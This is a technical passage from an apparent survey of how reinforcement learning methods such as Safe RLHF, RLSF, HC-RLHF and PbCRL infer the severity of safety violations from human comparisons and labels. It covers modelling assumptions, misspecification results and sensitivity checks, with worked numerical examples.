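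This cost partly measures how reliably annotators call an answer unsafe, which is different from how bad it is. Suppose every annotator marks both a mild insult and instructions for building a bomb as unsafe. The label terms push both costs up without limit, as with the 100 unanimous comparisons earlier. The two answers belong to different prompts, so no annotator compares them. The training set-up keeps their costs finite. In the second and third of their three training rounds, Dai and colleagues added 0.01 times the squared cost to the loss, which would stop both costs at about 3 if the label terms were the only other terms in the loss. They used no such penalty in the first round, so the costs were limited only by weight decay, which shrinks the network's parameters, and by stopping after two passes through the data.

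The language model then learns to maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit, using the Lagrangian method. With the first round's settings, an average cost 2 units above the limit raises the multiplier λ, the amount of helpfulness that offsets one unit of cost, from 1 to about 1.02 in one update. The annotators never state this amount. It depends on the limit, which Dai and colleagues set by hand at 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

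The original constraint required every answer to have a cost of at most 0. Training could not easily guarantee this, so a limit on the average cost replaced it. Safe answers have negative costs, so they can offset harmful ones. For example, nine answers at −4 and one at 6 have an average cost of −3, which meets even a stricter limit of −3.

Crowdworkers judged 53.1% of the original model's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.5% after three rounds. The researchers also added new adversarial prompts between rounds, so the drop is not due to the cost model alone. Seven fixed values of the multiplier, from 0.01 to 100, all gave a worse balance of helpfulness and harmlessness than the adjusted one. Using a plain safety classifier as the cost reduced harm much less, which suggests that the comparisons add information about degrees of harm.

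Later methods change how the reward and the cost are combined. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of an adjusted multiplier. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates text.

### Labels without comparisons

In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) use only labels. In their method, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), an evaluator watches a trajectory, divides it into segments and marks a segment unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step. The algorithm must then infer which steps were unsafe. The method assumes that each step has a cost of 0 or 1 and that the designer knows the limit on the total cost.

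The natural likelihood multiplies the probabilities that the individual steps are safe. This product becomes tiny for long segments, which makes training unstable. For example, if each of 100 steps has a 90% chance of being safe, the product is about 0.00003. RLSF instead gives every step the label of its segment and trains an ordinary classifier. With enough data, the classifier's estimate of the probability that a step is safe approaches the fraction of that step's appearances that were in safe segments. RLSF assigns the step a cost of 1 if this fraction is below one half.

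Suppose a harmless stretch of corridor appears in 30 unsafe segments, because robots often crash just after it, and in 20 safe ones. Only 40% of the segments containing it are safe, so RLSF marks it as unsafe. RLSF never marks a truly unsafe step as safe, because such a step never appears in a safe segment. Chirra and colleagues prove that, if the feedback covers every state, a policy that stays within the limit under the inferred cost also does so under the true cost. The inferred cost can overestimate the true cost unless each segment is a single step.

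RLSF used single-step labels in the hardest tasks of Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks with safety costs. In one task, a simple robot drives to a series of targets while avoiding obstacles, with a cost limit of 40. RLSF earned an average return of 24.7 at a cost of 35.1, close to the best run with the true costs, which earned 26.2 at a cost of 34.2. The inferred cost also worked for a robot with a different body, which earned 1.20 at a cost of 37.3, compared with 1.45 at a cost of 40.9 when it trained on the true cost. A script with access to the true costs provided all the feedback.

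RLSF does not estimate severity, so touching a vase for one step and hitting a person for one step each have a cost of 1.

### Comparisons without labels

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, drop the label terms from Safe RLHF and train the cost model on comparisons alone. Their method, HC-RLHF, adds a statistical test of the finished language model:

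1. Set aside some of the prompts.
2. Train the language model on the rest, under a deliberately strict version of the cost limit.
3. Have the trained model answer the prompts set aside, and calculate an upper confidence bound on its average cost.
4. Release the model only if the bound is within the limit, and otherwise report that no solution was found.

For example, suppose 4,000 test answers have a standard deviation of 5 and the user accepts a 10% risk of releasing an unsafe model. The bound is then about 0.1 above the measured average. With a limit of 0, a model with an average cost of −0.2 passes and one with an average of −0.05 fails.

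The guarantee covers the error from testing a limited number of answers, but it assumes the cost model is correct. If the cost model underestimates every cost by 0.5, the model that scored −0.2 still passes, although its true average cost is 0.3. The guarantee also assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test.

Without labels, it is unclear what a limit of 0 means. Each comparison pushes one cost up and the other down by the same amount, so the average cost tends to stay near its starting value. In a later study by some of the same researchers, the initial language model's average cost was about 0. If the same was true here, a limit of 0 only required the new model to be no worse than the initial one on average.

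In 30 trials with an accepted risk of 10%, HC-RLHF never released a model that exceeded the limit. If the trials were independent, this rules out a failure rate above about 10%, so it only just supports the stated guarantee. In single runs with five limits from 0 to −12, HC-RLHF met all of them, whereas Safe RLHF exceeded the limits of −9 and −12. All these tests used the learned cost model to check whether the limits were met. In an outside check, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's answer less harmful on 46 of 100 prompts, Safe RLHF's on 29, and neither on 25.

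The later study, *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), objects that an average can hide rare disasters. Its method, RAD, compares the costs of the new model's answers with those of the initial model's at each percentile. The gaps in the new model's favour must average at least 10 over all percentiles. Adding a constant to every cost doesn't affect these gaps, so the method doesn't need a fixed zero point for cost. But the condition ignores gaps in the other direction. A model that lowers the cost by 11 over 99% of the distribution meets the condition no matter how bad the worst 1% becomes. The proof that RAD reduces risk therefore requires these reversals to vanish, which the researchers say typically happens near the end of training.

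Some versions of RAD give more weight to the highest costs. With the version that counts only these costs, the cost model classified 97% of answers as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. However, RAD can control only the tail of the cost distribution that its cost model represents, and that model learns from ordinary comparisons.

### When a correct ranking gives the wrong average

Li and colleagues explain why Bradley-Terry cost models can underestimate the average cost. In robot tasks, one collision often leads to others, so a few runs have very high costs, but the models tend to produce a roughly symmetric distribution of costs.

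Suppose the cost limit is 20, and a policy has nine runs with a true cost of 10 and one with a true cost of 130. The average is 22, so the policy is unsafe. A cost model with its zero at the limit might give the nine runs −1 each and the bad run 5. It ranks and labels every run correctly, but the average is −0.4, which is within the learned limit of 0. The bad run's learned cost would have to exceed 9 for the average to be positive.

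The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't itself make costs symmetric, because occasional reversals between runs with similar costs would reveal the size of the gaps. In Li and colleagues' robot experiments, however, a program always chose the better run using the true costs, so the network and its training determined the spacing between the learned costs.

### The dead zone

The method of Li and colleagues, Preference-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning (PbCRL), uses comparisons and labels like Safe RLHF but asks more of unsafe trajectories. For a trajectory τ with learned total cost C(τ), the label loss is

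−log σ(−C(τ)) if τ is safe

−log σ(C(τ) − δ) if τ is unsafe

The interval from 0 to δ is the "dead zone", and δ acts as a margin in a comparison with an imaginary trajectory exactly at the limit. This margin strengthens the upward push on unsafe costs. For an unsafe trajectory with a cost of 1, the slope of the loss is 0.5 with δ = 1 and 0.27 without a dead zone.

Li and colleagues prove that, with the same starting point and learning rate, every unsafe trajectory has a higher cost at every step of training with the dead zone than without it. The learned costs are therefore more likely to exceed any given positive level, which they call a strictly heavier right tail. But raising all the unsafe costs by the same amount would also satisfy this theorem, without making the worst trajectories stand out from the less severe ones.

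The label loss on its own does almost exactly that. If a trajectory's cost starts at 0 and the step size is 1, the cost reaches about 6.9 after a thousand steps without the dead zone and 7.9 with δ = 1. These values are the same whether the true cost is 21 or 130. In the ten-run example, raising the bad run's cost from 5 to 6 changes the average from −0.4 to −0.3, so the policy still looks safe. A shift of more than 4 would correct the error, but that number can't be determined from the labels.

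The proof also treats each trajectory's cost as a separate number. In practice, a single network computes the cost of every trajectory by summing over its steps, and the comparisons also influence that network. The shared network and the comparisons may spread the costs more realistically, but the theorem doesn't show this.

The PbCRL loss also includes a term that rewards variance among the costs, because a policy learns slowly when all costs are similar. Multiplying every cost by a large number k multiplies the variance by k², whereas the other losses grow at most in proportion to k. The total loss therefore has no minimum, and the scale of the costs depends on when training stops. With a limit of zero, a common scale factor doesn't change which policies are allowed, but a dead zone of 1 has less effect when the costs are larger.

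### Adjusting δ during training

PbCRL first trains its cost model on 18,000 recorded queries with a fixed δ. It then collects 2,000 more while the policy is learning, because the new policy may behave differently from the recorded one. At this stage it also adjusts δ to reduce

(predicted share of unsafe trajectories − labelled share)²

If the model predicts too few violations, a larger δ should push more costs above zero. But the printed formula doesn't contain δ, and the predicted share changes only when a trajectory's cost crosses zero. Gradient descent on this formula alone would therefore not change δ, so a working program needs another rule for how δ affects the share.

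Even with such a rule, the update would calibrate how often violations occur but not how severe they are. In the ten-run example, the predicted and labelled shares are both 10% whether the bad run has a cost of 5 or 50. The squared difference is already zero, so δ would not change even though the average has the wrong sign.

### Results on simulated robots

Li and colleagues compared PbCRL with RLSF and a standard Bradley-Terry cost model adapted from Safe RLHF. They used a policy trained on the true costs as the reference. The table shows results, averaged over five runs, for the three navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium, where each collision adds 1 to the cost.

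| Task and measure | True costs | PbCRL | Bradley-Terry | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, cost (limit 20) | 20.7 | 18.5 | 27.0 | 8.2 |
| Goal, return | 23.5 | 23.4 | 24.3 | 5.8 |
| Push, cost (limit 35) | 36.2 | 34.9 | 41.9 | 20.1 |
| Push, return | 4.8 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| Button, cost (limit 40) | 38.3 | 37.5 | 50.8 | 4.3 |
| Button, return | 9.0 | 8.7 | 9.0 | −2.0 |

The Bradley-Terry results show the predicted error. In the Goal task, the average learned cost was 0.1, almost exactly at the learned limit, while the true cost exceeded the true limit by 35%. This error was hard to detect from accuracy, which was 85% for the Bradley-Terry model and 87% for PbCRL. In the Button task, the Bradley-Terry model was more accurate than PbCRL.

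The problem was smaller in three running tasks with a speed restriction and a cost limit of 5, where the Bradley-Terry policies had costs of 5.6, 4.9 and 5.9. The policy with a cost of 4.9 stayed within the limit and earned more reward than PbCRL did in the same task.

RLSF was at a disadvantage in this comparison because its labels covered whole trajectories, whereas Chirra and colleagues had used single-step labels in the Goal and Push tasks. Li and colleagues attribute RLSF's caution to the coarser labels. With them, its learned cost in the Goal task averaged about 90 when the true cost was 8, the overestimate its designers had warned about.

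PbCRL's training data also differed, because its recorded trajectories came from an agent trained on the true costs, while the other methods collected all their data during training. Varying δ within PbCRL is a cleaner test of the dead zone. The distance column in the next table gives the 2-Wasserstein distance between the learned and true cost distributions in the Goal task.

| δ | Goal cost (limit 20) | Goal return | Goal distance | Push cost (limit 35) | Push return |
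|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.1 | 24.6 | 38.9 | 42.5 | 4.2 |
| 0.1 | 27.5 | 24.8 | 33.5 | 40.3 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 18.5 | 23.4 | 16.8 | 34.9 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 16.5 | 22.5 | 29.1 | 30.9 | 3.0 |

The dead zone makes the policies safer, and δ determines by how much. The same kind of feedback gives an unsafe policy when δ is 0.1, a suitable one when it is 1 and an overcautious one when it is 2. A δ of 1 looks best because the researchers could check the policies against the true costs. A designer who has only people's labels can't compute the distance to the true distribution, so δ is in effect a prior assumption about how bad unsafe runs are.

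Li and colleagues consider the simpler alternative of giving the Bradley-Terry model a stricter limit. They report that this lowers the cost but gives a worse trade-off with reward. They also object that the true limit is hidden in people's labels, so a designer wouldn't know how far to move it. The same objection applies to δ. A value of 1 worked best in both of these tasks, but a household robot with rarer and more serious accidents might need a very different one.

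When PbCRL used only recorded data, its cost was 22.7 in the Goal task and 37.5 in the Push task, both over the limit. Collecting further queries during policy training brought the cost within the limit, so the dead zone accounts for only part of the improvement over the Bradley-Terry model.

### Human labels and noisy labels

Of these experiments, only the one on language models used human labels. Li and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on the Safe RLHF data, and Gemini 2.5 Flash compared its answers with those of the initial model. PbCRL's answers won 82.1% of the time on harmlessness and 80.7% on helpfulness, compared with 76.5% and 79.4% for Safe RLHF. The average learned costs were almost identical, at −3.03 and −2.97. These results are weak evidence for the heavy-tail explanation because they have no error bars and a single answer has no chain of collisions to produce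 a long tail.

PbCRL assumes that the labels contain no errors. False labels are harmful with a dead zone, because it further raises the learned cost of a safe trajectory that someone marks as unsafe. Li and colleagues tested the effect of random errors in the preference labels by measuring the distance between the learned and true cost distributions.

| Share of wrong labels | Goal, PbCRL | Goal, Bradley-Terry | Driving, PbCRL | Driving, Bradley-Terry |
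|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.8 | 42.7 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| 5% | 24.5 | 53.4 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 10% | 36.8 | 60.1 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| 30% | 82.8 | 79.6 | 9.4 | 10.2 |

In the Goal task, PbCRL kept its advantage with 10% errors but lost it with 30%. Annotators in the Safe RLHF study agreed on about two thirds of safety judgements, so an error rate well above 10% is realistic for difficult cases. People's errors also tend to be systematic, whereas the errors in the Goal task were random.

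In the driving task, where a car has to get past a blocked road, the two methods were almost equally far from the true distribution even without errors. Yet only the Bradley-Terry policy exceeded the cost limit. A closer match to the true distribution therefore can't be the whole reason PbCRL's policies are safer.

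## Modelling choices that change the inferred severity

Besides the prior and the margins, a likelihood needs assumptions about how reliable the person is, how to compare trajectories of different lengths, which features matter, what counts as one violation, and what a person judges when comparing two recordings. Changing any one of these can double or halve the inferred penalty, even if the person's answers stay the same.

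### The rationality parameter

In the Bradley-Terry formula, β appears only as a multiplier of the reward difference. Suppose a person compares pairs of trajectories that differ only in one violation, and prefers the one without it 90% of the time. Under the formula, β times the penalty then equals ln 9, or about 2.2. An analyst who assumes β = 1 infers a penalty of 2.2, and one who assumes β = 0.5 infers 4.4.

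This is harmless if the analyst infers every weight from the comparisons, because the living cost doubles too and the robot behaves the same. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, restate a similar result for softmax demonstrations: a wrong β alone never changes how the inferred reward ranks policies. But constraint inference usually fixes the nominal reward, and then only the penalty doubles. With a living cost of 1, the robot would accept a delay of four steps instead of two to avoid the same violation.

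As with demonstrations, a fixed nominal reward and detours of different lengths together determine β. If the same person is undecided when the clean trajectory lowers the nominal reward by 8, the penalty is 8 whatever β is, and the 90% preference then implies β = 0.27. The penalty estimate is least sensitive to β when the person is close to indifferent. Otherwise, a lower β moves the estimate further from the reward lost by taking the detour, upward if the person usually takes the detour and downward if they usually choose the violation. One violation in ten choices, with a detour that lowers reward by 4, gave a penalty of 4 + 2.2/β. Nine violations in ten give 4 − 2.2/β, so halving β from 1 lowers that estimate from 1.8 to −0.4, which would mean the violation is rewarded. If the person never gives an inconsistent answer, the fit keeps improving as β grows, and the data don't determine β.

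A prior on the penalty limits how much the estimate changes with β. With the 100 unanimous answers and a prior standard deviation of 10, halving β raises the MAP estimate from 7.2 to about 12 instead of doubling it.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, measured how much a wrong β harms reward inference in small grid worlds with coloured cells. They first estimated β from a simulated person's feedback on four known reward functions, five pieces for each, and then inferred an unknown reward from five more pieces. The fitted β worked about as well as the true one, and much better than a default of 1 when the simulated person was very unreliable.

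Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Ghosal and colleagues prove that when a person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as β rises. In the earlier detour example, a single violation practically rules out a penalty of 100 at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the same violation has a probability of about 7 in 100,000 under that penalty, and a long record of careful choices can offset this evidence against the penalty.

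They recommend erring towards a low β, but they judged estimates by how much reward the resulting policy lost. A low β is a problem for measuring severity because it inflates the penalty inferred for anyone who usually complies. Their set of 1,000 candidate rewards limited this inflation, whereas PBICRL's unbounded weights would not.

Fitting β also helped when the simulated people were short-sighted or paid most attention to extreme moments. It didn't help when they overestimated their chances of a good outcome, because the best-fitting β then varied between reward functions. In a study with seven people, fitting β improved inference from demonstrations, which were hard to give because the controls were slippery. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

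Kim and colleagues (2026) replace β with an upper bound on how much reward each demonstrator loses, but they still have to fix a scale for the rewards. They require the rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1, and note that the bounds must change in proportion if the designer uses a different scale.

### Trajectory length

PBICRL compares trajectories by their mean reward per step. One violation lowers that mean by a tenth of the penalty in a 10-step trajectory and by a twentieth in a 20-step one. With β = 1, the penalty must therefore be 22 at 10 steps and 44 at 20 steps to explain the same 90% preference. With cumulative reward, it would be 2.2 at both lengths.

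If every trajectory has the same length, taking the mean is equivalent to dividing β by that length. The HalfCheetah trajectories had 500 steps and a true penalty of 50 for each step past the boundary, so one such step lowers the mean by 0.1. With β = 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers the clean run is only 52%. If a real person preferred it 90% of the time, the inferred penalty would be about 1,100 per step. When lengths vary and the person judges by totals, no single penalty fits both the short and the long trajectories, so the estimate is a compromise that rises if the researcher adds more long trajectories.

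Taking the mean also means that comparisons can't determine the living cost. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't affect comparisons of cumulative reward between segments of equal length. With mean rewards, the constant cancels at any length. But adding it can change what a robot should do. In their example, each step towards a goal has a reward of −1, and changing this to +1 makes it best never to reach the goal. A smaller constant can still distort severity. If every step's reward rises by 0.9, the living cost falls from 1 to 0.1. A step in the orange region is still 10 units worse than an ordinary step, but the robot will now accept 100 steps of delay to avoid it instead of 10.

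In the point-mass task, PBICRL has a penalty weight that could in principle correct a wrong living cost. The weight multiplies a feature that equals 1 until the robot reaches the goal and the run ends. The feature's mean is therefore close to 1 for every completed trajectory, so the rankings contain almost no evidence about the weight. This may be one reason why plain Bayesian preference learning assigned the feature a penalty it didn't have.

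### Missing features and features that coincide

Suppose the orange region has a true penalty of 10, and delivery trolleys also pass through it, a hazard with a penalty of another 30 that the designer didn't list. If every recorded crossing of the region also crosses the trolleys' path, the algorithm infers an orange penalty of 40. If only some do, the estimate falls between 10 and 40, depending on how often the trolleys appear.

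Listing the trolleys as a second feature doesn't help if they always occur with the first feature. As with a penalty and an unmeasured attraction, the data determine only the total, and the split depends on the prior. If the total is 40, normal priors of equal width give 20 to each feature, while a prior that favours few constraints tends to put all 40 on one.

The robot behaves correctly as long as the two hazards occur together. If each has a penalty of 20, then in a building with orange floors but no trolleys, the robot takes a 15-unit detour to avoid 10 units of harm. In a building with trolleys but no orange floors, it crosses the trolleys' path to save 25 units, at a true loss of 30.

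### What counts as one violation

A recorded run enters the orange region twice, for three steps and then for five. The person is undecided between this run and one that avoids the region but has a nominal reward 40 units lower. The inferred penalty depends on what the feature counts, such as entries into the region or steps spent there.

| Counting rule | Violations in the recorded run | Inferred penalty | Predicted loss for a single two-step entry |
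|---|---|---|---|
| Each step | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| Each entry | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Each run | 1 | 40 | 40 |

All three rules fit the person's answer. But if the robot can avoid a single two-step entry by taking a 15-unit detour, it will cross under the first rule and take the detour under the other two.

The rules also create different incentives after a violation has begun. A penalty per step encourages the robot to leave quickly, which might mean rushing past someone. A penalty per entry gives a robot already inside no reason to leave, and a penalty per run gives it no reason to avoid a second violation. If the designer halves the time step, each crossing lasts twice as many steps, so a penalty per step must also be halved to keep the total for a crossing the same.

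Descriptions of a constraint can leave it unclear whether the penalty applies once per entry or at every step inside the region. Papadimitriou and Brown write that the robot incurs the penalty "upon entering" a region, but their indicator feature applies it at every step inside. A researcher can find out which rule people have in mind by asking them to compare one six-step visit with two three-step visits. Someone who finds them equally bad is counting steps, and someone who finds the two visits worse is giving weight to the number of entries.

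### Judging rewards, decisions or luck

The usual Bradley-Terry likelihood assumes that a person judges each recording by the sum of its rewards. Knox and colleagues call this sum the partial return, because a recording is often a short segment of a longer task. They give an example where it seems to describe human judgement poorly. One recording shows a car speeding towards a brick wall that it hasn't yet hit, and the other shows a car scraping the wall and escaping. The first has the higher partial return, but most people would probably prefer the second.

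They propose that people judge regret, meaning how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. If outcomes don't depend on chance,

regret(τ) = V\*(start) − [R(τ) + V\*(end)]

where V\*(s) is the highest cumulative reward obtainable from state s onwards. The probability that a person prefers τ₁ is σ(β[regret(τ₂) − regret(τ₁)]).

The two models can give very different penalties. Suppose two five-step clips start in the same place. In one, the robot takes a step through the orange region. In the other, it is still on the detour when the clip ends, six steps farther from the goal than in the first. The living cost is 1, β = 1 and the true penalty is 10.

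- A person who judges regret counts the six steps saved, so the crossing is 4 units worse, and they prefer the detour 98% of the time. An analyst who assumes partial return attributes that gap to the penalty alone and infers 4 instead of 10.
- A person who judges partial return ignores what happens after the clip, so the crossing is 10 units worse. An analyst who assumes regret thinks the person has already subtracted the six steps and infers 16.

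The first error changes the robot's behaviour even in the original building. With a penalty of 4, the robot crosses to save six steps, although the person rejected that crossing. The time saved is counted twice, once in lowering the penalty and again when the robot plans.

The error is less damaging if the analyst infers the whole reward instead of a penalty on top of a known one. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this case. The learned function approximates the optimal advantage, which is the difference between an action's value and the value of the best available action. According to *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, maximising it still leads to the same optimal policy. But the advantage of a crossing includes the length of the local detour, so a designer can't reuse it as a penalty in another building.

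The distinction disappears for complete, deterministic runs that start in the same state, because nothing follows the end of a run. It therefore matters less for PBICRL, which uses whole trajectories, than for methods that show people short clips.

When outcomes depend on chance, the inferred severity also depends on whether people judge outcomes or decisions. In an earlier example, walking beside a forbidden region carried a 5% risk of slipping into it, and a wider path lowered the reward by 2. Suppose a person watches recordings of one robot taking the narrow path without slipping and another taking the wide one. If they judge outcomes, the narrow path is 2 units better whatever the penalty, so their preference provides no evidence of severity. If they judge decisions, preferring the wide path implies a penalty above about 40 and preferring the narrow path implies one below about 40, so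 recordings without violations can bound the penalty from either side.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) uses separate models for judging decisions and judging outcomes. The decision model sums regret, V\* − Q\*, over the actions, which leaves out luck. The outcome model uses the change in expected return, R(τ) + V\*(end) − V\*(start), which includes luck.

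The evidence slightly favours regret over partial return as the basis for people's preferences. Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game in which a van lost money for each move and $50 for hitting a sheep, then collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. After the researchers fitted a reward scale for each model, the average log loss on held-out answers was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The models therefore gave the answers people chose a typical probability of 57% and 54%, respectively. Regret also produced near-optimal policies more often when there was little data. The researchers excluded anyone who preferred hitting a sheep, so the study couldn't test how severe people thought that was.

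They also prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one, whereas comparisons based on partial return may not. Even this guarantee covers only the optimal policies of one task, and many different penalties can lead to the same optimal policies.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that people's preferences closely followed either regret or partial return when they saw the relevant number on the screen or had been trained in that model. In a follow-up that asked people to apply their training in a new domain, the training failed for one of the models, perhaps because the procedure was too tiring. Changing only the wording of the question had smaller effects, which were significant only for some models and settings. A penalty inferred from comparisons can therefore depend on the instructions, even if the person's view of the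 rule hasn't changed. A researcher who plans to use the partial-return formula should at least ask people to judge only what happens in the clip.

### What the person could see and foresee

Inference from demonstrations also depends on the alternatives the analyst thinks the person had. Suppose someone crosses the orange region because the only detour they know of would lower the reward by 30, but the analyst's map shows a corridor that would lower it by only 4. The crossing shows the penalty is below about 30, but the analyst concludes that it is below about 4. Conversely, if a locked gate kept the person out of the region, an analyst who thinks the gate was open will take their detour as evidence of a high penalty.

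Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, used grid worlds with lava to simulate errors about which options a person was choosing from. In one experiment, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, all of which touched lava. The robot's model of the person's options also included a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The robot inferred badly wrong weights, and its policy earned 0.67 less reward than it would have with the right set of routes, in a world where the goal was worth 2.

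With randomly chosen sets of alternatives, the median loss was zero for every type of error. The worst losses came when the options the person had only partly overlapped with the options the model assumed, and the person's options did not include the best one. Comparisons mostly avoid this problem because both options are on the screen.

A person may also fail to look ahead, so the inferred penalty depends on the discount factor the analyst assumes. Suppose someone is undecided about a violation that would save 10 units of reward 20 steps later. The inferred penalty is 8.2 with a discount factor of 0.99, but only 3.6 with a discount factor of 0.95. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared inference using the correct model of a biased person with inference that always assumed a softmax with β = 10. Using the wrong model harmed inference far more than the biases did, and some biases made inference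 easier when the model accounted for them.

### How much a small error matters

Theorists disagree about whether a nearly correct model of the person gives a nearly correct reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that reward inference is robust to many kinds of error under a softmax model of choice, but to none under the assumption that people act optimally.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, have one pessimistic result and one optimistic one. For any data set with continuous actions, they can construct a person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount and still causes a large error in the inferred reward. The construction is artificial, because the person deviates at exactly the recorded actions. Under a condition called strong log-concavity, the expected squared error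 in the weights is instead at most

(2/c) × (KL divergence between the person's policy and the model)

where c is the minimum curvature of the log-likelihood over all candidate weights.

This bound is of little use for severe penalties. In the example where a detour lowers the reward by 4, suppose the KL divergence is 0.01, roughly the divergence between violation rates of 10% and 15%. If the candidate penalties run from 2 to 6, c is about 0.1 and the typical error is at most 0.44. If they run up to 14, the likelihood is almost flat at the top of the range, so c falls to 0.00005 and the bound rises to 21, which is larger than the width of the range.

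Hong and colleagues' experiments support the optimistic result, because the inferred reward improved steadily as the model of the person improved. The experiments used simulated people who underestimated the randomness of a grid world, were short-sighted or were still learning to land a spacecraft, as well as landings by ten real people. But each experiment inferred only one number, either the reward at a goal or the position of the landing pad, and none inferred a penalty.

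Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic. They prove that any error in the assumed discount factor or dynamics, however small, can leave the inferred reward about 0.5 away from the true one, on a scale from 0 (the two rewards rank all policies identically) to 1. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the result on dynamics to any policy that can be derived from Q\*. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward and measure error by the distance between weights, which can be small even when two rewards rank policies in opposite orders.

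These theorems allow the reward to be almost any function of states and actions. Penalizing only a few listed features leaves much less room for such errors, and Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the reward may help if the true reward satisfies the restriction. The errors in the discount example can still occur, but they grow gradually with the mistake in the discount factor. Using 0.989 instead of 0.99 changes the inferred penalty by about 2%.

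### People who are still learning

Most of these models assume that a person behaves the same way throughout. Suppose someone new to a building faces 100 choices between crossing and a detour that lowers the reward by 4. They cross in 10 of the first 20 choices, before they understand the rule, and never again. Pooling all the choices gives a violation rate of 10% and a penalty of 6.2. The last 80 choices alone give a penalty of at least 7.7, with no upper limit. The pooled data set an upper limit only because they include the crossings the person made before understanding the rule.

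In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer in such cases. They first assume only that the learner's average loss per step, compared with the best policy, shrinks to zero. The observer can then find the best action by copying the learner's latest one. But they prove that no method can reliably recover the reward values, because a learner that settles on the best action stops providing evidence of how much worse the others are.

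In the second model, the learner keeps making softmax errors while its estimates of the rewards improve. An observer can then infer the reward values from how often the learner takes each action. The observer must already know β and the sum of all the rewards, so the scale and the zero point still come from assumptions. The results are theorems, with no experiments on people. They suggest that practice helps an observer infer severity only if some of the person's choices remain close.

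### Using a penalty in another task

Several of these errors can go unnoticed in the original task, because behaviour there depends only on whether the penalty is larger or smaller than the reward lost by taking each available detour. If every detour lowers the reward by either 4 or 12, penalties of 5 and 11 produce the same behaviour, and no test in that task will distinguish them. If a new task offers a detour that lowers the reward by 8, only the penalty of 11 will make the agent take it. Yue and colleagues' transferred penalties failed in this way.

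The learned reward and the new task's reward also need a common unit. A designer may combine a reward r̂ learned from preferences with the new task's reward as (1 − ω)r_new + ωr̂. A learned penalty of 10 then equals 10ω/(1 − ω) in the new task's units, which is 2.5 when ω = 0.2 and 40 when ω = 0.8. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* reports that results depended strongly on ω. The person's comparisons can't determine ω if none of them involved the new task's reward.

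A penalty is more likely to transfer to a new task if the designer records it in terms of what it was measured against, such as "ten seconds of delay per second in the region", rather than as a bare number. This still assumes that a second of delay matters as much in the new task as in the original. A ten-second delay may be trivial for a cleaning robot but serious for a robot carrying a defibrillator.

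### Sensitivity checks

An analyst can test most of these assumptions with the data already collected. The most useful result to record for each version of the model is the longest detour the robot would take to avoid one typical violation, because raw penalties have different units under different counting rules.

1. Refit with β halved and doubled. If possible, also estimate β from comparisons of clean trajectories whose nominal rewards differ by known amounts.
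2. Refit with cumulative and mean rewards, then separately on short and long trajectories. A large difference between the short and long fits suggests the wrong treatment of length.
3. Calculate how strongly the feature counts correlate, and refit without each feature in turn. If removing one feature greatly changes another's penalty, collect recordings that separate them.
4. Count violations per step, per entry and per run.
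5. Compare partial return with regret on held-out answers, fitting the reward scale separately for each model, as Knox and colleagues did.
6. For demonstrations, refit without the early part of each person's record, and check which routes the person knew about.
7. Predict a few choices in a different task, then ask the person to make them.

Three values of β, two treatments of length and three counting rules make 18 combinations. Running all 18 would take less than 17 hours at the speed of PBICRL's HalfCheetah runs, which took about 55 minutes each. Versions based on regret take longer because they require planning.

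The versions don't have to agree exactly. If the longest acceptable detour ranges from 7 to 18 units across versions and the robot will only face detours of 3 or 30, every version leads to the same behaviour. If the robot will often face a detour of 12, the analyst should show the person that detour next to the violation and ask which is better.

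## From a posterior over penalties to estimates of cumulative reward and safe policies

Even under a single set of modelling assumptions, the posterior contains many possible penalties, but the robot has to choose one route. Suppose a shortcut gains 15 units of nominal reward over the clean route and involves one violation. The penalty is 10 with probability 0.6, 20 with probability 0.3 and 100 with probability 0.1. A robot that plans with the MAP penalty of 10 expects a net gain of 5 units and takes the shortcut, while one that plans with the posterior mean of 22 expects a net loss of 7 and stays on the clean route. Neither estimate shows the 0.1 probability that the shortcut loses 85 units.

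### From sampled weights to cumulative reward

With a linear reward, multiplying a trajectory's feature totals Φ(τ) by each posterior sample of w gives posterior samples of its cumulative reward. In the example, the shortcut earns 15 more units of nominal reward than the clean route but commits one violation, so its relative value is +5, −5 or −85 for penalties of 10, 20 and 100.

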